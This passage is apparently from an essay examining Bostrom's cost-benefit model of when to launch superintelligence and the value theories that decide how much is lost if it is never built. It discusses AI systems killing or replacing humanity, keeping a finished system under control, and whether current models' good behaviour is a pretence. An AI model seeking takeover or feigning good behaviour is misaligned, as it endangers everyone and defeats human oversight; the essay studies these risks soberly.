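| The same, with life afterwards twice as good | now | 6.7 years |
| The same, with risk aversion as well | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting has a much larger effect on the choice between now and never than this table suggests. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth only about 33 years today, and 40 years are worth about 18, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 44%. The claim that superintelligence would be worth a very high risk therefore depends on people caring about their life in the year 3000 nearly as much as about their life next year.

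However, discounting can favour speed if life after superintelligence is much better than life now, since an impatient person wants the better life to start soon. But even an infinitely good life wouldn't always justify launching immediately. If the risk is falling by 10% a year, then in the basic model, launching is never optimal while the risk is above about 19%, because a person who badly wants the better life also wants to survive long enough to get it.

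Few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or ended it immediately. Bostrom allows for this by counting each extra year of life as worth a little less than the one before. He takes the rate of decline from health economics studies, which imply that doubling a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. By itself, this adjustment lowers the break-even risk only from 97% to about 93%. The studies asked people about lives of ordinary length, and nobody knows whether the same curve would hold for lives lasting centuries.

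Giving priority to the worst off, by contrast, favors a shorter wait before building superintelligence. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if it goes wrong and more to gain if it goes well, and many of them can't wait for better odds. Poor countries have younger populations, but Bostrom finds that this doesn't reverse the conclusion, because people there still have fewer years left on average. He also rejects the idea that a life is complete at about seventy, which would lengthen the wait by giving more weight to the young.

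The case for speed based on the worst off assumes that they would get the treatments. An 80-year-old in rural Chad can't afford many of the medicines that exist today. Bostrom leaves aside most questions about who would benefit from superintelligence. Those questions matter here because if the rich received a thousand extra years and the poor received very little, the poor would be taking the same risk for a much smaller reward.

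### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

All these models assume that safety improves at a steady rate, but Bostrom expects the fastest progress just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence. In one version of the model, the risk then falls by 70% a year for the first three or four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that. The risk would fall by roughly half in the first 16 months.

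Bostrom finds that if such a system existed today, the best pause before releasing it would be about four months for an initial risk of 5%, 16 months for a risk of 20% or 50%, and a little over six years for a risk of 80% or more. The pauses tend to end exactly when one stage gives way to a slower one.

In this model, speeding up is sometimes the best choice. Suppose the system would normally arrive in five years, safety improves by only 5% a year until then, and the initial risk is 20%. If people could choose how fast to go, the best plan would be to develop the system immediately and launch it 16 months later, almost four years earlier than they otherwise would. With an initial risk of 80%, they should let the five years pass and then wait another two. Bostrom sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should develop the system quickly and then take great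 care in launching it.

The advice depends on rates of progress that are illustrative rather than measured. It also depends on developers being able to keep a finished system under control for a year or more while they study it, which Yudkowsky and Soares would deny. If they are right, building the system quickly would only bring the danger sooner.

Bostrom adds safety tests in a final version, so that people can launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. He assumes crude tests that can tell a terrible system from a tolerable one, but not a 10% risk from a 20% risk. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about five years and lower the average risk at launch from 23% to 21%. In another, they shorten the wait by two years and slightly raise the risk. The tests always improve the expected result if whoever is in charge is willing to act on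 them.

Bostrom's conclusions are conditional. He adopts the person-affecting view for this paper only, setting future generations aside. He says the analysis "does not on its own imply support for any particular policy prescriptions", partly because a real pause could go wrong in many ways. In a note on the version he posted online, he says he had planned to analyse the question from an impersonal view too, but that this "might never get done".

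Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) had already shown how much the answer depends on whose interests count. It found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept more. Binder therefore worried that spreading safety techniques might not always reduce the overall danger, because a ruler who would hold back at a 90% risk of death might go ahead at 40%.

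### If AI only replaced us

Bostrom sets the long-term future aside to study one view at a time, but Matthew Barnett, an advocate of faster AI development, argues that we should nearly always set it aside. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Effective Altruism Forum, 26 January 2026), he points out that nobody would start a terrible war because of its calculated benefits over the next billion years. People can barely predict the effects of a housing policy over twenty years, so he thinks we should judge AI by its effects on people alive now.

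Barnett's more original argument is about extinction. When Bostrom argued in *Astronomical Waste* that safety matters far more than speed, he was thinking of disasters that would leave the universe empty, such as an asteroid that sterilised the Earth. But AI systems able to destroy humanity would presumably survive, and Barnett expects they would build a civilisation and might eventually spread through space. He calls this a "catastrophe of replacement". It would be dreadful for the eight billion people it killed, but Earth-originating intelligence would survive, so he thinks the loss would not be astronomical.

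If Barnett is right, both the possible gain and the possible loss should be counted in present lives. An AI powerful enough to kill everyone would also be powerful enough to cure most diseases, so the two are about equally large. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he estimates that nearly a billion people would die during the delay.

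At current death rates the number is closer to 620 million, but his judgement about both cases still holds on his own terms. One percentage point of extinction risk means about 80 million expected deaths, and about 62 million people die each year. So if we count only deaths among people alive today, one percentage point of safety is worth a delay of about 16 months, compared with more than 10 million years in *Astronomical Waste*. This gap is far larger than any disagreement could be about how fast researchers are making AI safer.

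Barnett's argument about replacement can't close that gap by itself. One reader, commenting on Barnett's post as Denkenberger, replied that the argument works only if a universe run by AI would be worth almost exactly as much as one run by humans. A difference of even one part in a billion, added up over the whole cosmic future, could outweigh everything that happens to people now alive. Barnett answered that preventing an AI takeover today would probably only postpone the end of human control, and only briefly by cosmic standards. Denkenberger responded that this assumes humans are certain to lose control eventually, and that if there is a 1% chance they won't, the stakes are still astronomical.

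I think most readers who accept adding up future lives will side with Denkenberger. They could add that a delay might change what replaces us as well as when. If a society gradually handed over to minds it had studied for a century and had good reason to think were happy, its future would differ from that of a society that lost control by accident in 2030.

The worry about consciousness matters for the same reason. Barnett considers it confused, because he sees no justification for thinking that biological brains have a quality that computers can't reproduce. He may be right that computers can be conscious, but the particular systems that won a struggle with humanity might not be. Another commenter, Dylan Richardson, suggested that their minds might be much stranger than ours, perhaps consisting of brief flashes of experience or bursts of agony. If there is a one in ten chance that the successors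 would feel nothing, a takeover loses a tenth of the cosmic future in expectation, which on an impersonal view is far more than eight billion lives.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, Barnett calls the preference for human values over AI values "largely arbitrary and baseless, from an impartial moral perspective". He respects the autonomy of many humans he strongly disagrees with, and he would treat an advanced AI the same way. But a person can respect her neighbour's right to vote without wanting him to rule the country. By almost any moral standard, some values are worse than others, such as those of an AI that would fill the universe with suffering or with nothing but identical machine parts.

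He limits the stakes to present lives mainly because he is sceptical about long-term prediction, but he applies that scepticism unevenly. The forecast that victorious AI systems would settle the cosmos is also about the far future. If we can't make such forecasts, we can't be confident that anything valuable would follow us. Most effects of most policies probably do fade with time, but extinction is unusual because it is permanent.

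Barnett's practical case depends more on his belief that AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay wouldn't help much than on philosophy. He points out that aircraft, lifts and anaesthesia became safe through widespread use, as people found faults and fixed them. This is true of technologies whose early failures killed a few people at a time. He also sees no empirical reason to suspect that the good behaviour of current models is a pretence. He wrote that in January, and many employees of the leading labs have since become much less sure that their strongest models are safe.

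### Would anyone agree to the operation?

Bostrom's paper drew many objections, especially on LessWrong, an online forum on rationality and AI where he also posted it. One target was the comparison with surgery. A heart patient chooses the operation and risks only his own life, but launching superintelligence would risk everyone's life, including those of healthy children and people who had refused. Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent", and calls the omission elitist.

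When a LessWrong reader made a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that the patient would presumably make the final decision, and that somebody can still set out the trade-offs to help him. He added that the decision about superintelligence probably won't come from a perfectly legitimate process, so it is worth knowing which way to nudge it. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation but a weaker defence of the analogy, because surgery without consent is wrong even when it would improve the patient's life expectancy.

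Häggström also accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, in which a writer makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim here would be that humanity should hurry, and the modest one that this conclusion follows from certain assumptions. Bostrom accepted that people might well quote him in this way. Some sentences in the paper are unconditional, such as the one about surgery that opens its abstract, and busy politicians are more likely to remember those than the appendices.

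Other readers said that the model leaves out much of what existing people want. Parents want their children to live, and many people would hate for the world to end even after their own deaths. Bostrom says that a grandmother might accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, but that younger people might accept an earlier one for their parents' sake, and he thinks the two may roughly cancel out. I doubt that they do, since most parents would give up far more years for a child than they would want the child to give up for them. Bostrom agreed that the wish for the world to continue would need a separate analysis, which he had postponed.

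One reader programmed the model and found that even a modest concern for the future changes the answer considerably. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for later generations would wait about eleven years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be 6% instead of about 19%. To reach this result, people need only care a little about what happens after their own deaths, not about 10<sup>52</sup> lives.

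The models also assume that superintelligence, if it doesn't kill us, will give everyone a very long life, but that might not happen. One of Barnett's commenters pointed out that a new drug takes at least seven years or so to win approval, however quickly a machine invents it. Barnett himself says that medical progress needs factories, supply chains and hospitals as well as ideas. The go/no-go model would also count a future as a success if people lived for 1,400 years while a few others used obedient AI to dominate them forever, an outcome that some LessWrong readers feared as worse than death.

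If a superintelligence that spared us had only a one in ten chance of giving us 1,400 years, and otherwise left our remaining life expectancy at 40 years, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 77%. If the chance were one in a hundred, it would fall to 25%. These risks are still high, so Bostrom doesn't need to be certain about life extension, but they are well below 97%.

People might also live much longer without superintelligence. If they had an even chance of reaching 1,400 years through ordinary medicine or weaker AI, the break-even risk would be only about 49%. Several readers thought Bostrom should have estimated this chance. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI, since most of them would live to benefit. But he gives no probability for such a breakthrough. In the comments he said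 that progress in longevity medicine had been slow, though he agreed that speeding it up would be a good way to make longer waits worthwhile. Barnett doubts that specialised medical AI could defeat ageing by itself. He thinks the general abilities that make AI dangerous would also make it useful.

Most people will first object that nobody would accept a 97% chance of death. Häggström says ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and would think you were crazy for asking. Bostrom replied to a similar objection that he never meant 97% as an acceptable risk. It is only the risk at which building superintelligence stops raising life expectancy, in a model that ignores many other things people care about.

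That reader also noticed a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. The model therefore gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies and a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the other 3% a very long life. Almost everyone would find the plan monstrous, but for anyone who cares at all about the future, the gamble is worse, because the plan is certain to leave people who can have children and carry on. Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even when the numbers are the same, and that some people would object to how unequal the plan's outcome is. Both points help explain why the plan seems so terrible, but neither makes the gamble more attractive.

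Another critic asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned in the same way. People in the fourteenth century also faced certain death. Under the go/no-go model, they should have accepted a gamble with a small chance of near-immortality and a large chance of extinction. If they had, we would probably not exist. On a strict person-affecting view, that doesn't count against their choice, because we weren't alive to lose anything. Bostrom doesn't claim that this view is right, but he regards it as one part of a more plausible morality. He told his critics that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving all possible future people. That seems true of most budgets, but I know of no government that would be content for its citizens to be the last people, as long as they lived well.

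## Views on which forgoing superintelligence loses little or nothing

Bostrom's case for building superintelligence quickly for the sake of people alive today relies on it giving them centuries of extra life. If it would not, the same concern for existing people supports almost the opposite conclusion. Several other, quite different theories of value also imply that humanity could live out its time on Earth without superintelligence and miss rather little. On each of them, f, the share of value lost if nobody ever builds superintelligence, can be small.

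### Making people happy, or making happy people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we want to make people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Greaves and Ord's *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* formalizes this idea in two ways. One adds up only the well-being of people who live now or lived in the past, and the other adds up only that of people who will exist whatever we choose.

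If superintelligence arrived safely but had no effect on ageing and did not improve the lives of people alive now, they would have about 40 years left either way, and the 10<sup>52</sup> possible lives in space would add nothing to either sum. Then f is zero, and even a permanent ban is better than building superintelligence if building it carries any risk.

But even a small chance of a much longer life raises f well above zero. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, given how badly people forecast technology, nobody should put the chance of living people reaching such a future below about 1%. On the previous section's figures, a 1% chance of 1,400 years puts f at about 25%. If superintelligence instead made living people's remaining years twice as good without extending them, f would be 50%. So a person-affecting view makes the loss small only for someone who expects superintelligence to do little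 for living people.

The best-known objection is Parfit's non-identity problem. Who comes into existence depends on which people meet and which sperm reaches which egg, so any policy that changes how people live will, within a few generations, change who is alive. Nobody in 2300 could complain that we denied them superintelligence, because they would never have existed if we had built it. But the same reasoning rules out most other complaints they might have about our choices. Suppose a government buries radioactive waste in cheap drums, which leak 300 years later and sicken people whose lives are still worth living. Those people also owe their existence to the policy, so anyone who excuses relinquishment on this ground must also excuse the government's decision to use those drums.

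Some defenders accept that. Others amend the view by adding that when the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which they are better off is better, whoever they turn out to be. This condemns the drums, but it also restores part of the loss from relinquishment. If ten billion people will be alive in 2300 either way, and superintelligence would make their lives twice as good, then f is 50% for that generation. The amended view still gives no weight to the extra people in other galaxies.

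Neutrality about extra lives is also harder to state than it sounds. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, explains an argument by the philosopher John Broome that involves only two people. The numbers measure how well each life goes.

| Outcome | Afryea | Beom-seok |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | never exists |
| B | 5 | 1 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

If an extra life worth living is neutral, B is not worse than A. C is better than B, because the same two people exist and their total wellbeing is higher and equally shared. So C can't be worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that Afryea is worse off and Beom-seok exists, and adding Beom-seok was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a real harm, and Mogensen shows that it can cancel out a real benefit in the same way.

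If everyone alive today is in Afryea's place and the possible inhabitants of other galaxies are in Beom-seok's, someone who accepts greedy neutrality need not count it as a loss that the galaxies stay empty. But she may also be unable to object to a superintelligence that filled them with happy people and left everyone alive today somewhat worse off. She can therefore answer the charge that relinquishment is a catastrophe, but only by a view that takes away much of her case for relinquishment. The two sums that Greaves and Ord describe avoid this problem by leaving Beom-seok out entirely, even if his life would be torture.

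### The full cup

People alive today would also lose little if a normal lifespan is already enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" stance. On this view, a person is like a cup of limited capacity, and after about seventy years there is little point in pouring in more life. The stance differs from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, on which people who die young miss their fair share of years. If everyone lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably rise to 500 too, but on the full cup stance about seventy years would still be enough.

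On this view, a woman of thirty who would reach seventy anyway has 40 valuable years left. The 1,360 years that superintelligence would add count for almost nothing, so for her f falls from 97% to nearly zero, unless superintelligence also makes life better. A man of 75 has little to gain from a longer life and little to lose if the launch goes wrong. Children have the most to lose from a failed launch, so the best date for building superintelligence moves considerably later.

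Bostrom thinks that people who find this attractive are confusing old age with what usually comes with it, such as illness, loneliness, dependence and the expectation of worse. Without these, he sees no reason why another year should be worth less to someone because she has already lived seventy. He cites a study of hospital patients aged eighty and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for the patients underestimated this reluctance. The study is good evidence against the claim that life after seventy has hardly any value, but much weaker evidence about the value of a nine-hundredth year, because the patients were not asked about living that long.

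In his 2001 essay "L'Chaim and Its Limits", the bioethicist Leon Kass defended a limited lifespan even for healthy people. He argued that people take life seriously because they know it will end, and that wanting ever more of it for ourselves fits badly with making room for children. That may be true, but life expectancy has more than doubled since 1800, and hardly anyone thinks this has made people too frivolous and should be reversed. Kass's argument also gives no reason to forgo a cure for childhood leukaemia, so even if he is right, some of what superintelligence might do for the living would still be a gain.

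### When more lives add less and less

A third way to lower f is to deny that value grows in proportion to the number of lives. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe a choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia", a wonderful future confined to our solar system, and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal future across the cosmos and otherwise extinction. If value did grow in proportion to the number of lives, the gamble would be far better. Most people would take the utopia, which suggests that they think value levels off as the number of lives grows.

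A simple function shows what follows. Let N be the number of good lives in the future, and let the value of that future be

**V = N / (N + K)**

The value can never exceed 1, and it reaches 0.5 at K lives. A future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives is worth almost exactly 1 for any K in the table below, so f is approximately K / (10<sup>16</sup> + K), where 10<sup>16</sup> is the number of lives in a billion years on Earth. The last column uses the earlier example of a pause that would cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and q is the chance that the pause becomes permanent.

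| K | Value of 10<sup>16</sup> lives on Earth | f | The pause is better if q is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.01% | 99.99% | below about 11% |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 9% | 91% | below about 12% |
| 10<sup>16</sup> | 50% | 50% | below 25% |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 91% | 9% | anything |
| 10<sup>11</sup> | 99.999% | 0.001% | anything |

The result therefore depends almost entirely on K, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. Setting K at 10<sup>11</sup> seems far too low, because it would mean that a future with only as many people as have lived so far is already half as good as any future could be. But it's hard to say why 10<sup>15</sup> is better than 10<sup>17</sup>. The result also depends on how long people survive. If Earth's population died out after a million years instead of a billion, there would be only 10<sup>13</sup> lives, and with K at 10<sup>15</sup>, f would be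 99%.

Bounded views have other difficulties. If the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, then lives elsewhere count towards it. In the function above, B good lives on other planets affect f exactly as adding B to K would. So if aliens account for 10<sup>20</sup> lives, f is 99.99% even when K is 10<sup>15</sup>. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove a much more general result, that when the background population is large enough, many theories that don't add up value agree with ones that do. The problem may arise even without aliens, because most of the creatures that have ever lived on Earth were wild animals, as Mogensen points out, and their lives may count as well.

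It would be strange if the wisdom of a ban on superintelligence depended on how many aliens there are. A defender can avoid this by applying the ceiling only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to caring about what happens inside our own bubble in the ocean, however many other bubbles there are. They object that such a view breaks a basic rule of choice under uncertainty. Roughly, the rule is that one option can't be worse than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of goodness and a better chance of reaching some.

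Bad lives raise a further problem. Suppose that good and bad lives have separate ceilings, each with K at 10<sup>15</sup>, and that value is the first total minus the second. If one person in a hundred on Earth has a miserable life, the Earth-bound future is worth about 0.82. In a future of 10<sup>52</sup> lives, even if only one person in a billion is miserable, both totals reach their ceilings and the future is worth almost nothing. A nearly perfect cosmic civilisation would then be hardly better than extinction, which is hard to accept even if supporters of relinquishment might like the comparison with Earth.

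The alternative is to subtract the bad lives from the good ones before applying the ceiling. But then a universe in which immense happiness and immense misery cancel out exactly would be worth nothing, and adding one happy solar system could make it nearly ideal. Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a nearly ideal future is easy to reach on only a few views, which are rather implausible.

Another argument for proportional value starts from ordinary conservation. *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste* points out that it seems natural to think saving a resource for future generations matters twice as much when twice as many people will benefit. This is persuasive about people who will exist anyway, but it doesn't show that creating twice as many people is twice as good, which is what believers in diminishing value deny.

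Someone who rejects every bounded view can still deny that life on Earth would be nearly worthless. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future with a hundred-thousandth of the best possible value needn't be barren or hollow. Our own world with all the pain removed might score no higher. A tiny fraction of an enormous good can still be very good, so a large f is compatible with a future that everyone in it is glad to have.

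### When a larger future could be worse

*The case for suffering-focused ethics* (Gloor, 2016) describes suffering-focused ethics as an "umbrella term" for views that give primary or particular importance to preventing suffering. In *Suffering-Focused Ethics*, Vinding (2020) asks us to imagine walking past a house where someone is being tortured, when we could help at no risk to ourselves. He thinks it would be hard to consider anything else more important. If so, it should also matter a great deal whether a future in space would include many cases of such suffering.

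Suppose a happy life counts as +1 and a miserable life as −w, and that a share s of all lives are miserable. An average life then adds

(1 − s) − w × s

which is positive only if s is below 1 / (1 + w). Someone who counts a miserable life as a thousand times as bad as a happy life is good will want a larger population only if fewer than about one person in a thousand is miserable. If it is one in a hundred, each additional life makes the world worse by about nine units on average. A cosmic civilisation with that share of misery would be 10<sup>36</sup> times as bad as an Earth-bound one, and relinquishment would prevent an enormous harm.

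The share might well be that high. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* warns that cultural, evolutionary and technological forces could give many future beings lives dominated by severe suffering. Large projects might cause some of this suffering as a side effect, and whoever controlled the resources might inflict some of it deliberately.

A cosmic future could also be worse without anyone suffering badly. On a critical-level view, an extra life improves the world only if it goes better than some positive threshold. Mogensen applies this view to the economist Robin Hanson's forecast of an economy run by copies of human minds, in which copies that last minutes or hours do most of the work. Such short lives would presumably fall below the threshold, so the more of them there were, the worse the future would be. Bostrom's 10<sup>52</sup> lives are of normal length,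 but whoever owned the computers might not choose to run lives of that length.

The obvious objection is that this neglects happiness. If only suffering counts, a paradise in which one person has a headache is worse than a lifeless planet. The philosopher R. N. Smart argued in 1958 that on such a view it would be good to kill everyone painlessly. Mogensen notes that this doesn't quite follow, since animals would go on suffering, but the conclusion would be no more attractive if it included killing animals too.

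Most suffering-focused writers can reply that they don't think only suffering counts. Gloor says most of these views are pluralistic, and Knutsson and Vinding say the main concern is usually severe suffering, not mild discomfort. Someone with a pluralistic view can oppose killing and value happiness but still refuse to accept torture for some in exchange for happiness for others.

That reply also makes the case for staying small less certain, because it then depends on how much misery there would be. AI could substantially reduce suffering or increase it on an astronomical scale, according to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *The Case for Suffering-Focused AI Governance*. Disease and predation might continue on Earth for another billion years without superintelligence, whereas people who had it might reduce the share of lives that are miserable to below one in a thousand. But for someone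 who cares only about the total amount of suffering, a cosmic future would have to reduce that share by a factor of 10<sup>36</sup> just to contain no more suffering than life on Earth, and it is easier to think of ways to fail at that than ways to succeed.

### Keeping what we already have

Counting lives may be the wrong approach. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended what he called small-c conservatism, a "bias in favour of retaining what is of value" even when something of greater value could replace it. On this view, a museum shouldn't burn a Fra Angelico in exchange for two slightly better paintings. As Mogensen explains, Johann Frick applies a similar idea to humanity. Frick thinks humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the right response is to want it to continue. This explains why most people hope that humanity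 will last but don't want the world to be as crowded as possible.

Samuel Scheffler reached a related conclusion in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013). He asks readers to suppose that they will live out their natural lives, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He thinks many activities, such as seeking a cure for cancer, would then seem pointless. If he is right, much of what we value now depends on there being people after us, but a billion years of successors on Earth would be enough, even if they numbered far fewer than 10<sup>52</sup>. On Scheffler's and Frick's reasons alone, then, f is close to zero. On the same reasons, it would be a loss if superintelligent machines replaced us, however happy the machines were.

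Conservatism is a weaker defence of relinquishment than it seems, though. Cohen describes a bias, which a good enough alternative can outweigh. Cohen's reasons also don't count against settling the galaxies if humanity survives on Earth as well. Someone who wants humanity to last should also worry that, within about a billion years, people will have to leave Earth or protect it from the Sun. Superintelligence might help with either.

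Mogensen also questions whether humanity deserves to be conserved. Robert Nozick wrote that after the Holocaust, the end of humankind would no longer be "a special tragedy". Over the past 500 years, people have driven mammals, birds, reptiles and amphibians extinct at rates at least as high as those of the great mass extinctions. A conservative who values species and ecosystems might therefore see humans as a threat, much as we see a dangerous AI.

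In *The Case against Perfection* (2007), the political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that the wish to engineer ourselves and our children expresses a drive to mastery, which makes it harder to appreciate our abilities as gifts. He was writing about genetic enhancement, but superintelligence would offer far more mastery. Bostrom takes almost the opposite view, and suggests that permanently ruling out any transformation of human biology might itself be an existential catastrophe. Sandel's argument is a good reason to be careful about which powers we use, but a weaker reason to deny every later generation the choice, since they may understand better than we do which limits are worth keeping.

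Human achievement may give a better reason to forgo superintelligence. The philosopher Thomas Hurka has discussed the principle that the first ascent of a mountain or the first proof of a theorem is worth the most, and that repetitions are worth less and less. If superintelligent machines proved every interesting theorem first, human mathematicians could only repeat their proofs. But Mogensen points out that even without superintelligence, people might run out of firsts in a billion years, unless the range of possible achievements is very large. If it is that large, there may be enough firsts for both people and machines.

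### Does humanity have to fulfil its potential?

Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, objects to the idea of potential itself. In the 2021 essay "Against Longtermism", Torres says that longtermists rely on a flawed analogy between humanity and an individual person. When the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey died at 26, the world lost everything he might have gone on to do, and longtermists think of human extinction in a similar way. But Ramsey had plans and a life of his own that death cut short, whereas humanity as a whole has no such life, so it is unclear who would suffer if it never spread through the galaxies.

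Torres is right that the word "potential" can make an optional ambition sound like a duty. A couple who could have had eight children but had two don't owe anyone an explanation. Similarly, if humanity decides to stay on one planet, it is hard to identify anyone with a right to object, except people alive at the time whom superintelligence would have saved.

However, Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on a duty to fulfil potential. He uses "potential" only as a measure of how good the future could be, and someone who thinks one future is much better than another has a reason to prefer it even if nobody has a right to it. A rich country may have no duty to build a great library, but it can still be a pity if it never does. So Torres's criticism doesn't settle how large the loss would be, which still depends on whether lives that never begin matter. The criticism is stronger against people who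 use "potential" to justify risks or sacrifices that living people haven't accepted, because a better outcome may not be enough to justify those.

### Being unsure which theory is right

Few people who study these theories are certain of any of them. The usual proposal is to weight each theory by how likely it is to be true. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to simply adding up lives, on which f is almost 100%, and a 50% chance to the bounded view with K at 10<sup>15</sup>, on which f is 9%. The average f is about 55%, so the pause in the earlier example is worthwhile if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 22%.

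But that average depends on the assumption that the best possible future has the same value on both theories. One could just as well assume that 10<sup>16</sup> good lives on Earth have the same value on both. If that value is 1, the best cosmic future is worth 1.1 on the bounded view and 10<sup>36</sup> on the additive one. The average f is then almost exactly 100%, even if the additive theory has only a one in a million chance of being right.

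Greaves and Ord find the same pattern in a more modest example. They imagine settling 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of Earth's population, and the settlers' lives would be half as good as ours. Starting the settlement would lower the quality of life of people now alive by a tenth for a century. If the additive and person-affecting theories give the same value to helping people who already exist, the additive theory favours settlement 100 million times as strongly as the person-affecting theory opposes it. By this method, someone who was 99.999% sure of the person-affecting theory should still vote for settlement. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who conclude that something must be wrong with the method.

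The simplest way to stop one theory from overpowering the rest is to follow whichever seems most likely. But Greaves and Ord point out that if that theory has only a 10% chance of being right, this can mean choosing an option that is 90% likely to be much worse. Another way is to set the value of extinction at 0 and the best possible future at 1 on every theory, as the 55% average did. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that people using this method would have had to cut the additive theory's weight in everyday choices to less than a billionth when astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought. They favour methods that give the additive theory more influence, but draw no firm conclusion.

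A suffering-focused theory makes the problem worse, because its stakes also grow with the population. Suppose someone is 90% confident that happy and miserable lives count equally and 10% confident that misery counts a thousand times as much. Suppose also that one life in a hundred will be miserable. If the two theories agree about how good a happy life is, a cosmic future is slightly bad when weighted by her confidence in each theory. If they agree instead about how bad a miserable life is, the same future is very good. Her beliefs are identical in both cases, and neither theory determines which comparison she should use.

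She may not need to choose a theory for every decision. In the earlier example of a ten-year pause that halves a 20% risk, someone who adds up lives could accept up to about an 11% chance that the pause becomes permanent, and someone who cares only about living people and expects them to gain 1,400 years could accept up to about 4%. Someone who holds the full-cup stance, the bounded view with K at 10<sup>15</sup>, or Frick's conservatism could also accept a higher chance. So unless she thinks that even a successful future would probably be bad, she can support a pause with a 2% chance of becoming permanent without deciding between the theories, though she would have to decide if the chance were 30%.

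## Whether a good long-term future needs superintelligence

The share of value lost if nobody ever builds superintelligence, f, depends heavily on which futures people could reach without it. Working that out takes biology, engineering and economics, as well as a theory of value to rank the possible futures. If people could cure ageing and settle the galaxies with ordinary tools and enough time, f might be modest even for someone who measures value by adding up lives.

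### Three meanings of "necessary"

People who say that a great future needs superintelligence could mean any of three things:

- Superintelligence is part of technological maturity by definition.
- Superintelligence is the only way to get the other great goods, such as an end to ageing or the settlement of space.
- Superintelligence is the fastest way to get them.

The claim about definition makes "never building superintelligence would be an existential catastrophe" almost true by definition. Bostrom expects a mature civilisation to be able to spread through space with self-replicating probes, redesign human biology, run emulations of human brains on computers, and create superintelligent minds. A civilisation that could do everything on this list except the last might have settled a billion galaxies and gone a million years with hardly anyone dying of old age. On a strict reading it would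 still have stagnated permanently, but it is hard to see why anyone should regret that. Bostrom himself cares about these capabilities because people could use them to bring about something valuable, such as enormous numbers of long and fulfilling lives.

So the argument depends mostly on the claim that there is no other way to get those lives. If superintelligence is merely the fastest way, never building it mostly causes a delay, which hardly matters in a billion-year future. But people alive today may not live long enough to benefit from a slower way.

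For someone who adds up lives, a rough formula is

**f = 1 − c × w**

where c is the chance that people eventually get the other goods without superintelligence, and w is the share of the best future's value that those goods would supply. (It ignores the tiny value of a future confined to Earth, and leaves aside the chance that some other disaster comes first.) With an even chance of getting goods worth 80% of the best future, f is 60%. The claim that superintelligence is the only way amounts to saying that c is close to zero.

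### What people could reach with enough time

Disease and ageing look like problems that people could solve without superintelligence, given enough time. No known law of physics requires bodies to wear out within a century, and Greenland sharks live for several centuries. The main obstacle is testing, because a trial of a treatment meant to add fifty years of life could take fifty years. But five thousand years would leave time for a hundred such trials, one after another. A superintelligence might choose better treatments to test, but it would also need evidence from human bodies.

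Material abundance doesn't seem to need superintelligence either. The Earth receives roughly 9,000 times as much energy from the Sun as humanity uses. Malo Bourgon thinks real abundance is impossible without superintelligence. He may be right about this century, but to extend the claim to a million years, he would need to argue that people would run out of workers or ideas.

Settling space is harder. A craft moving at 2% of the speed of light could cross the Milky Way in about five million years, which is soon enough, but we would need to build machines that can land on an unfamiliar asteroid, mine it and copy themselves. They would have to do this without help from home, because a radio message takes over four years to reach even the nearest star. That probably requires AI that can deal with surprises about as well as a good human engineer, though it isn't obvious that it requires anything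 better.

However, settling space late is very different from settling it with inferior technology. The distance a craft can cover before the expansion of the universe outruns it is roughly proportional to its speed, so the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the speed. At 99% of the speed of light, settlers could reach about 97% of the 20 billion galaxies still reachable in principle. At 50% they could reach an eighth, and at 10% only a thousandth. If human engineers never got past 50% and a superintelligence would have reached 99%, humanity would settle 2.5 billion galaxies but lose 87% of the value it could have had, assuming value simply adds up. For someone who adds up lives, technology that permanently stalls slightly below the best possible is therefore far worse than a delay of a million years.

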